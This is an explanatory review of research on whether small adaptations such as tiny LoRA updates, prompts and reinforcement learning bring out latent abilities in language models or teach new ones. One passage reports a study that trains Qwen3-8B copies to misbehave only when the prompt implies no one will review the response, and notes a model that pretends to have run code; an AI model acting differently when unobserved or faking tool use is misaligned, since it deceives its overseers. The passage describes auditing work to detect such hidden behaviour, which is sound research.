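An adapter for a large model can still contain millions of numbers. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and other researchers trained far smaller sets of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap in score between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model each set closed. If the pretrained model scores 20% and the fully tuned one 80%, a score of 50% closes half the gap. Training between 10 and 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. As the number of trained parameters increases, the share of the gap closed fits a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This pattern held across several kinds of task and several model families and sizes.

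These counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer. But Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, point out that the result came from searching across training settings and random seeds. A single random draw with standard settings could do worse.

Small adapters work for reasoning as well. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the s1 team's thousand problems, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They put a rank-1 adapter on each of the seven weight matrices in every layer, which added less than 0.03% to the model's parameter count. The score rose from 23.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 (60.0% with full fine-tuning), from 83.4% to 91.0% on MATH500 (92.2%), and from 49.0% to 58.1% on GPQA (59.1%). The adapter recovered between 73% and 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.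 The 73% is for AIME, where the adapter fell three problems short of full fine-tuning out of 30.

Rank-1 LoRA can't go much lower, because it needs a row and a column for every matrix, about 3 million numbers for an 8-billion-weight Llama. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got around this with a method they call TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix W, they compute the singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. They keep the top two directions and change the matrix only by recombining them:

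W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the decomposition, the Ps are fixed random matrices, and only the vs are trained. Many weight matrices can share the same vs, so the total number of trained parameters can fall to one.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school word problems with reinforcement learning, adjusting only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a test of such problems. When they adjusted 120 parameters, it scored 95%. The size of the improvement is unclear because they report the model's score before this training as 76% in their text and 88.2% in a table. Training the 13 parameters therefore added either 15 points or about three.

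Their results after training on harder problems are more informative. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the same model scored 40.3% before this training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion weights trained. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. The 40.3% and 55.2% scores come from another team's paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gaps.

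The result depends on the kind of training. With supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, training 13 parameters gave 83% accuracy and training 120 gave 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details that don't matter, such as word choice, and that supervised training has to use capacity on all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on which of its own answers were right, so the irrelevant differences average out over many attempts.

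The result also depends on the model. Larger Qwen models came within 5% of their best performance with fewer trained numbers than smaller Qwen models did. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the tests were mathematical, and all but one of the Qwen models in the main comparison had already been instruction-tuned.

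### When a small adapter falls short

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized supervised datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. When a dataset was too large for the adapter, learning slowed, and it slowed sooner at lower ranks. Using a large batch of examples in each training step also hurt LoRA's performance more than it hurt full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank did not help.

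We can roughly estimate when an adapter will run out of room. In earlier experiments on artificial data, networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token. By that estimate, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would fit in fewer than 400,000 parameters, while a trillion tokens of pretraining text would need about 500 billion. This probably overestimates the room an adapter needs, because a model can learn the general pattern in its examples without memorising them. *Bits That Count* uses excess description length, a measure of the generalizable information a model absorbs, to predict more precisely when LoRA will fall behind.

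Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity. In the algorithms Thinking Machines tested, each attempt at a problem provides about one bit of information, based on whether the answer was right. Their training used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and as expected, it matched full fine-tuning. The team used a Llama base model because Qwen's pretraining on mathematics would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds.

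*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* notes that high-rank adapters often fail to reach the updates that full fine-tuning finds, even when they have the capacity to represent them, and suggests that the training process may have trouble finding them. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, even when the resulting models score equally.

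Which parameters are trained also matters. Most language models alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Thinking Machines found that an adapter with 250 million parameters on the attention layers did worse than one with 240 million on the MLP layers. Ward and colleagues saw the same pattern in their reasoning adapter, which still beat the untuned model after they removed its attention parts but did badly after they removed its MLP parts.

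Sehanobish and Lovering tested placement more finely. They froze A and trained only some entries of B, chosen either at random or by a test that takes less than ten seconds. Before training, the test runs about 50 examples through the model and selects the entries with the largest or most consistent gradients. The table gives their results for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 50,000 trained entries in the supervised case and 10,000 in the others.

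| Training and test | Untrained | Random entries | Selected entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, average of seven general tests | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, MATH500 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 43.6% | 41.4% |

In supervised fine-tuning, successive steps push the weights in much the same direction, so almost any subset of them makes progress. In reinforcement learning, the pushes from successive steps are nearly unrelated and cancel out for most weights, so only a few weights are pushed the same way often enough to move far.

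This seems to conflict with TinyLoRA, which relies on random matrices and works with reinforcement learning. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to instruction tuning, since Morris and colleagues reported their 13-parameter results on instruction-tuned models. In Sehanobish and Lovering's own experiments, random entries raised one instruction-tuned Llama from 43.6% to 50.2% on MATH500, nearly the full-LoRA score, but did not help it on GSM8K. A test with random entries alone would not have shown how much the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen could gain from reinforcement learning.

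Studies have found the important parameters in different parts of the network. Between 70% and 98% of the entries Sehanobish and Lovering selected were in the first five layers, whereas the parts of Ward's adapter with the greatest effect were mostly in the later layers. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) found in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* that much of a trained adapter can be removed. They kept only some of the directions in which it changes a matrix's output and continued training, and keeping two or four directions per matrix always gave the best result. But they tested two 3-billion-weight models and adapted only the last four layers, so their results don't cover the early ones.

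### What so few numbers can hold

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits in total, about as much as 26 characters of text, which is too little space to write down the methods of school mathematics. Almost all of the tuned Qwen model's mathematical knowledge must therefore have been in its frozen weights. Morris and colleagues propose that only the model's style had to change, for example towards longer answers.

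The same argument is much weaker for larger adapters. Ward's adapter had up to about 10 million parameters, which could store about 20 million bits at 2 bits each. Its training data was about 10 million tokens, or roughly 10 million bits. On these rough figures, the adapter could have memorised the entire dataset, so training only 0.03% of the parameters does not prove that the reasoning was latent. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* offers better evidence. A rank-1 adapter substantially improved models with 32 billion weights, but the same methods did not help smaller models. If the adapter contained the skill, the smaller models should have improved too, although their adapters would also have been smaller.

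A tiny update can have a large effect because it acts on every token the model reads or writes. For example, a slight push towards rechecking each step can change thousands of tokens of reasoning, yet "recheck each step" takes very few bits to state. An update too small to store much new knowledge could therefore still give the model a new habit.

The size of the update also doesn't show how much training it took to find. In the experiments on harder problems, the training set had 8,523 problems, and the model attempted each one eight times in each of three passes, about 205,000 attempts in all. The team also tried seven learning rates for each size of update and kept the best. Finding the 26-byte update took thousands of problems with answers a program could check.

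The number of parameters that must change depends on the task, the method and the search, so it is more informative when two models or two behaviours are compared using the same procedure. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use such comparisons to look for hidden behaviours. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, each in its own way, only when the prompt implied that no one would review the response, and five control copies that never misbehaved. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompting attack. They then fine-tuned each model on overt examples of the bad behaviour, but let only a random 5% of the parameters change. The models with the hidden behaviour learned it faster and more fully than their controls. This difference disappeared when too few parameters could change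 for either group to learn anything, and when all of them could change, since both groups then learned the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run computer code. With 5% of an adapter's parameters, it reached 64% of the level of pretence that training the whole adapter produced. It reached 0% for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had ever found it doing. Any capable model could produce these behaviours if inclined to, so the method measures inclination more than ability. It has not yet been compared with other auditing methods in a realistic audit. The right percentage of parameters also varies. Google's Gemma 3 needed 15% to 25% of the adapter to express distress fully in one experiment and 5% in another, so an auditor has to try several percentages and run a control at each.

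## How can bringing out an ability be told apart from teaching it?

A small adaptation may be a thousand solved problems, a 26-byte update or a page of prompt text. These sizes are in different units, and none of them shows how much of a skill the adaptation supplied. Two groups of researchers have proposed measuring adaptations in bits instead. Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for the shortest program that makes a model do a task well, while Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model takes in from its training examples. Both reason that if a skill takes many bits to specify and an adaptation contains only a few, most of the skill must already have been in the model.

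### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each one, and a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, an input might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make. The answer "five" scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task T at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

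C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

The program has to contain everything it needs. To solve 90% of school word problems, it would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, and nobody knows how short such a program could be. A second version of the measure gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }.

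The information that a model's weights contain about a task is the difference in length between the shortest program that performs the task without the model and the shortest that does so with it. If the first takes ten billion bits and the second takes 5,000, the model supplies all but 5,000 of the ten billion.

This measure extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Kolmogorov complexity requires the exact string, but task complexity allows for a score of 90%, which may take far less information than a score of 100%. No procedure can compute either measure in general. Researchers can only write a program, run it and measure its length. A shorter program may exist, so every published figure is an upper bound.

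Such a program can contain a compressed prompt, which it puts before each question. It can instead contain compressed training examples, which it unpacks batch by batch and uses to fine-tune the model, then answers the questions with the fine-tuned model. Or it can contain the trained numbers of a LoRA adapter, usually at 16 bits each. Compression of the prompts and examples uses the model's own predictions, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space.

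The program's length also includes the Python script, but not the software libraries the script calls or the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their mathematics adapters on 395,000 problems, but each program's length is only that of the adapter and its script. By the same rule, the 13-number update described earlier would count as 208 bits plus the length of a script, however much training it took to find.

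In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that reaching a high score on many useful tasks takes a long program without a pretrained model, but only a short one with access to it. This version doesn't need definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the original left vague, but it leaves "short" and "high" undefined. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cutoffs, so they plot the best score they could reach at each program length.

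### Half a kilobyte of adaptation

The team tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, and the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3. For most of the experiments, they used each model from the end of its first training stage, before any midtraining. Those experiments are therefore cleaner tests of pretraining than studies that start from a "base model" already trained on instructions and worked solutions.

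The team used three tasks. GSM8K has school word problems. FLORES has sentences to translate from English into French, which the team scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. IFEval has requests with rules that code can check, such as writing only in lower case. IFEval has no training data, so the team had a post-trained Olmo 3 model write ten answers to each of about 15,000 similar requests, and kept 37,000 distinct correct answers. For each task, the team tried many programs, including ones that fine-tuned the model on between 8 and 32,768 examples, and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score.

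Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo model's score to 72.2%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo's score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Instruction following took more information, and the models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

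If the 4,358-bit program used a prompt, as the shortest programs mostly did, the code for the prompting script took up 3,704 bits and left about 650 for the prompt itself. At two bits per token, that is enough for roughly 300 tokens, so a couple of solved problems would fit if their wording is fairly predictable to the model.

It also means that the exact figure depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity of every task by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a program of several megabytes but could be larger than the measurement itself for a program of half a kilobyte. We can safely conclude that a very small prompt was enough, but not that school mathematics takes exactly 4,358 bits.

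Further gains required much longer programs. The largest Olmo model reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one ImageNet photograph. That program is about 275 times as long as the first one and solves six more problems in every hundred. Even the longest programs the team tried did not improve much on it.

Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a small set of examples among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest. Measuring in bits also shows that a change that is small per weight can be large in total. Other researchers had earlier compressed the change that fine-tuning makes to about one bit per weight, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, that is still three billion bits. The whole GSM8K training set compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that stores the data and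 repeats the fine-tuning is a hundred times shorter.

### Random, pretrained and post-trained weights

A short program might work because the task is easy to learn from scratch. To test this, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to networks with random weights. On GSM8K, the best score with a 7-billion-weight Olmo was 1.1% when its weights were random and 67.6% when they were pretrained. On IFEval, the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random network probably reached 26.6% because even nonsensical text can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas. The architecture, training data and methods were the same in both cases, so pretraining must account for the difference.

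This comparison partly makes up for a gap in the theory. Nobody can measure C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, because that would mean finding the best possible program for school mathematics from scratch. One crude upper limit is the size of a model plus the program that adapts it. The largest Olmo has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a self-contained program that scores 72.2% needs at most 64 gigabytes plus half a kilobyte, and could be much shorter. Without C(T_δ), the amount of information a model contains about a task is also unknown. The restated hypothesis therefore relies on the length of the adapting program and treats C(T_δ) as plausibly high.

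The team then ran the same tests on the finished, post-trained versions. Before post-training, the 7-billion-weight Olmo needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and one of 25 million bits for IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved its scores. SmolLM3 changed the most. Before post-training, its GSM8K score did not level off until the program reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes.

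That last figure almost certainly overstates how much information SmolLM3 needed. Its three billion weights fill about six gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a program of this size must contain a complete copy of the fine-tuned model and make no use of the pretrained weights. The team made its full copies by fine-tuning on the GSM8K training set, which compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored this dataset and repeated the training exactly should get the same score with about four megabytes. That is still some 3,000 times the 10,000 bits that suffice after post-training, so the required length does drop, but by much less than the gigabyte figure suggests.

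Post-training shortened the programs and also raised the best scores the team could get from SmolLM3. The best score on GSM8K was 58.4% for the pretrained model and 82.8% for the finished one, and on IFEval it was 49.6% and 70.5%. In their plain-language summary, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that their results support the intuition that post-training adds little new information. However, no program they tried brought the pretrained SmolLM3 within 24 points of the finished version on GSM8K. A better program might exist, but post-training might also have taught the model something.

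Two features of the comparison make this hard to settle. First, both models' post-training mixes included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the finished models had already been trained for these tests. The team acknowledges this, and also plotted curves for translation and for a test of whether one sentence follows from another, to separate the two effects. Second, the pretrained versions date from before midtraining, so the apparent effect of post-training includes the effect of midtraining. For SmolLM3, midtraining added 3.2 trillion tokens to the 8 trillion of the first stage, while post-training used 37.5 billion distinct tokens.

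### The bits a model absorbs from its examples

A program that stores training examples has to store every detail, including ones that no amount of learning could predict, such as whether a solution uses "so" or "therefore". Donoway and colleagues subtract this unpredictable part.

One way to send data uses two identical copies of a model, one held by the sender and one by the receiver, who have agreed on how to train them. The sender has questions with their answers, and the receiver has only the questions. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's current predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on that answer and go on to the next. If the model is learning, its predictions improve and later answers take fewer bits to send. At the end, the receiver has all the answers and can reproduce the sender's trained model without having been sent any weights.

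The total cost is the sum of the losses on the answers, each measured just before the model trains on that answer. Some of that cost would remain even with the fully trained model, and its loss on new test questions is an estimate of how much. Excess description length, or EDL, is what remains after subtracting it:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*),

where ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the cost of answer i before the model has trained on it, n is the number of answers, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on the test questions. The finished model may have gone through the data many times, but only the first pass counts towards the sum.

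Suppose that four answers take 3.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to encode, and the finished model's test loss is 0.5 bits per answer. The total is 4.7 bits, and the finished model would need 2.0 bits for four new answers, so the model absorbed 2.7 bits. Now suppose that the number of bits per answer falls evenly from 3.0 to 0.5 over 1,000 answers. The total is 1,750 bits, and the finished model would need 500 bits for 1,000 new answers, so this model absorbed about 1,250 bits. The two models have the same starting loss and the same final loss, but the second absorbed more than 450 times as much information.

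If the answers are random, the model can learn nothing from them that helps with new questions. It may memorise the training answers, but each one still takes as many bits to encode as a guess the first time it appears, and so does each test answer. The expected EDL is therefore zero, however long the training lasts. A negative value on average would mean that training had made the model worse at predicting new answers.

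### A rise before the fall

Total EDL has no obvious cutoff between bringing out an ability and teaching one, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. The table continues the two invented cases, assuming that training could stop after any number of answers and that the loss stays at 0.5 bits once it reaches that level.

| Number of training answers | Loss falls almost at once: bits absorbed per answer | Loss falls over 1,000 answers: bits absorbed per answer |
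|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.00027 | 0.13 |

When training brings out an ability, Donoway and colleagues expect one answer to give the model nearly everything it will gain, so each further answer lowers the average gain per answer. When training teaches the task, the average rises until the model has learned it and only then falls, so they take an initial rise as the sign of teaching.

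A simple model of learning shows where the rise could come from. Suppose a task consists of K separate facts that come up equally often, and a model learns each fact from one example. Early examples take many bits to send because the model can't yet predict them, but the finished model still fails on most test questions, so few of those bits count as absorbed. As the model covers more of the facts, each additional example contributes more. The average absorbed per example peaks at about 1.79K examples, or 179 for a task with 100 facts, and then falls as examples begin to repeat what the model knows. This is only an illustration, since real skills don't divide so neatly into facts.

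A model can improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format, which can look like elicitation even when the model lacks the skill. For instance, if every answer has to begin "The answer is", the model learns the phrase within a few examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

A single example could be enough to bring out an ability if pretraining has already reduced the possibilities to a short list. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" as the answer to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so learning that the answer is "yes" provides three bits of information and identifies the rule. Those three bits then improve the model's answer to every later question.

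However, the paper overstates this point. It says that the average information a label gives about the rule can be as large as the uncertainty over all the rules, even if the label has little entropy. That is impossible, because the average can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer. A single well-chosen answer can give much more. In the example, "yes" gives three bits but turns up only one time in eight, and "no" gives about 0.2 bits, so the average is about 0.54 bits.

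### Experiments with known starting points

*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information from a single example can often bring out much of its best performance, and that teaching a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, in several model families.

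Donoway and colleagues summarise results from a companion study of Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The two patterns appeared in all the models, on both arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers took a task that had shown the teaching pattern and trained the model on a related skill before measuring again. One such skill was multiplication written with the usual symbols. The original task then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The researchers knew the related skill was present because they had trained it themselves, and the measure changed in the direction it should.

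The companion study also measured how much information a small adapter can absorb before it falls behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, that is 30,000 to 300,000 bits for elicitation and over 3 million for teaching. Oddly, the same adapter reaches its limit sooner when it has less to learn. Donoway and colleagues suggest that the limits reflect how much information each kind of task requires, but they leave the theoretical explanation open.

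EDL also depends on how the model was trained. If the learning rate is too low, the loss falls slowly and many answers add more to the total than they need to. The invented case in which the loss falls over 1,000 answers could therefore be a latent ability trained with overcautious settings. A high EDL may only reflect inefficient training, although a low one is good evidence that little information was needed. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the training method fixed when comparing models or tasks.

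An evaluator looking for a rare ability has to choose the test questions carefully. EDL averages over the whole test set, so a rule that saves one bit on 1% of questions improves the average loss by only 0.01 bits per question. A model could learn a dangerous skill that shows only in a few specialised requests, and the skill would barely affect the average on a broad test. The current theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, where every question comes with an answer to encode. Donoway and colleagues say it needs further work before it can apply to reinforcement learning.

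### When scores keep rising

Several critics attacked the superficial alignment hypothesis before anyone restated it in bits. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and Raghavendra and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score. Raghavendra and colleagues found instead that scores keep rising as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, so on many tasks a model can still improve a good deal after 1,000 examples. Under a power law, each doubling of the dataset multiplies the score by about the same factor. If 1,000 examples give 30% and 2,000 give 33%, then 4,000 should give about 36%.

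Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their version includes the target score for this reason. For the same model, a task can be simple at a target of 72% and extremely complex at 95%. This fits the largest Olmo model's results, where the last six points added a lot of complexity.

The reply removes the contradiction by weakening the hypothesis. In the restated version, a short program must reach a high score, but the rest of the improvement can require any amount of new information. The early improvement may be all that matters for a chatbot's everyday answers. But much of a model's value in competition mathematics or professional work may lie in the later improvement, which takes more data, and the critics' finding still applies there.

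### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the hypothesis by training only a language model's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. They froze everything before it, reasoning that changing only the final layer can restyle the output but can't affect how the model relates one part of a text to another. To avoid adding outside knowledge, they trained the layer to match the token probabilities of the developer's own chat model.

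They used Meta's Llama 2 models and compared the untuned model, the version with a retrained final layer, and the chat version.

| Test | Model | Untuned | Final layer retrained | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful, informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
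| Truthful, informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On tests of toxic and harmful answers, retraining the final layer brought the rate of bad answers to zero, as did the chat version. Chen and colleagues calculate that retraining this layer also recovered, on average, 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of that in truthfulness. The retrained layer corrected the first ten or so tokens of a response almost completely, but was less successful with later ones.

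In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen. The untuned model just added up the three prices per dozen. With a retrained final layer, it wrote out the steps as the chat model did and correctly calculated the three costs as $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues take such errors as evidence that tuning also improves a model's ability to combine information, which the final layer can't supply.

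Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this method confuses how much a model changes with where it changes. When they retrained only the final layer of the 7-billion-weight Olmo, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than others they had found. Llama-2-7B's final layer has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, about 131 million weights, so an unrestricted change to it takes more than two billion bits to describe. A LoRA adapter spread through the network can be far smaller and do more. They see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if the final layer can read it off directly.

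This is good evidence against the claim that reasoning requires a large change, but it doesn't contradict what Chen and colleagues found. In Llama 2, polite refusals and well-organised answers were available from the frozen internal state, while some of the improvement in arithmetic depended on changes earlier in the model. Their experiment doesn't show whether those changes were tiny, like a 13-number update, or contained something new.

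In the same tests, small adaptations did little for a weaker model. The smaller Llama 2 scored 5.8% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on LIMA's thousand examples and 4.9% with the URIAL prompt, while the largest Olmo reached 72.2% with half a kilobyte. Measured complexity, like the number of examples needed, therefore depends on both the model and the task.

### New rules that take few bits

Suppose a city invents a parking rule that takes two sentences to explain, and the task is to apply it to cases described in English. The task is very complex without a model, because the program would have to handle all the ways people describe where and when they parked, but with a model the program needs only a prompt containing the two sentences. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, nearly all the information about the task is therefore in the model, even though the model can't have contained the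 rule before anyone invented it.

The measure gets the proportions right, because most of the work is understanding the cases. But a low total doesn't show that the decisive part was already there. The same is true of a training set with a low EDL, because a model may learn a simple new rule from only a few examples. To tell whether the few bits selected an existing ability or added a missing fact, researchers have to know what those bits contain and what the model had learned before.

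This matters for a proposal by Vergara-Browne and colleagues to measure how much information a model contains about a dangerous task before its developer publishes the weights. If the model contains very little, publishing the weights would not make the task easier. But the calculation requires the complexity of the task without the model, which nobody can yet estimate well. A tester can more easily show that the model contains a lot of information about the task, by finding a short program that makes the model perform it. Failing to find one proves much less, since a shorter or better program may exist.

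## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or select what is already there?

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from answers written by someone else, which can contain things it did not know. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes every answer itself and receives only a score for each, so this training might only pick out good answers the model could already write. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, states the common view that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Several experiments support this view, but others show models solving problems after reinforcement learning that they practically never solved before.

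### How rewards reweight a model's own answers

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Whenever a group of sampled answers includes a right one, GRPO makes the tokens of the right answers slightly more probable and those of the wrong answers slightly less. The updated model generates the next group, so right answers appear a little more often, and the effect compounds.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a single problem x, the ideal end point then has an exact formula:

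π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave to answer y, r(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every right answer gains on every wrong one by the same factor, exp(1/β). If that factor is 1,000, a success rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, becomes odds of 1,000 to 99, or 91%. A right answer that had a probability of zero still has a probability of zero.

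In practice, a correct answer that the model very rarely produces helps training little more than one it never produces. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer only 0.8% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to new ability, because the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal.

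The formula treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on problems a model sometimes solves may therefore change how it handles problems it never solves. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens and how large the effect is.

### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then compute

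pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one.

If 2 answers out of 100 are correct, pass@1 is 2%. For k = 50, a group of 50 answers has no correct one only if both correct answers are among the 50 left out. The chance of that is (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about 25%, so pass@50 is about 75%. A simpler method treats 2% as the true success rate and computes 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, which gives 64%. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the formula above in 2021 because the simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average.

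Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in a single attempt, while pass@k with a large k measures how many problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. Training can raise one and lower the other. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
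| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The score would triple with one sampled answer per problem, but it would halve with 256 because the model no longer produces the rare correct answers it once gave to problem B.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many attempts.

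For one Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the base version and the version trained with reinforcement learning could both solve 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Only the base version could solve another four, and neither could solve the remaining seven, so the trained version solved no problem that the base version could not. On MATH500, the trained version could solve five problems that the base version could not, but it failed on 18 that the base version could solve.

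Some of the correct answers in these counts could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, and for most of them found at least one valid solution. They also measured the probability of the trained model's answers under the base model, and found that these were among the answers the base model was already likely to give.

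By contrast, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions scored well above its base model however many answers Yue and colleagues sampled. This strengthens the suspicion that the s1 and LIMO models learned something new from their teachers' solutions.

The study is strong evidence about the kind of training common in early 2025, which used fairly small models and short runs, mostly on mathematics and code. It does not show that the formula's limit holds for all reinforcement learning.

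### One problem, or random marks

Some researchers have reduced the training signal to see how much of the improvement remains. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems.

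Training on one problem cannot teach a model competition mathematics, so the model must already have had nearly all of that ability. But most of the 37.6-point rise came from answer format, since Wang and colleagues calculate that 8.6 points remain after correcting for it. The other 29 points are consistent with what Liu and colleagues found when they changed only the template around the questions.

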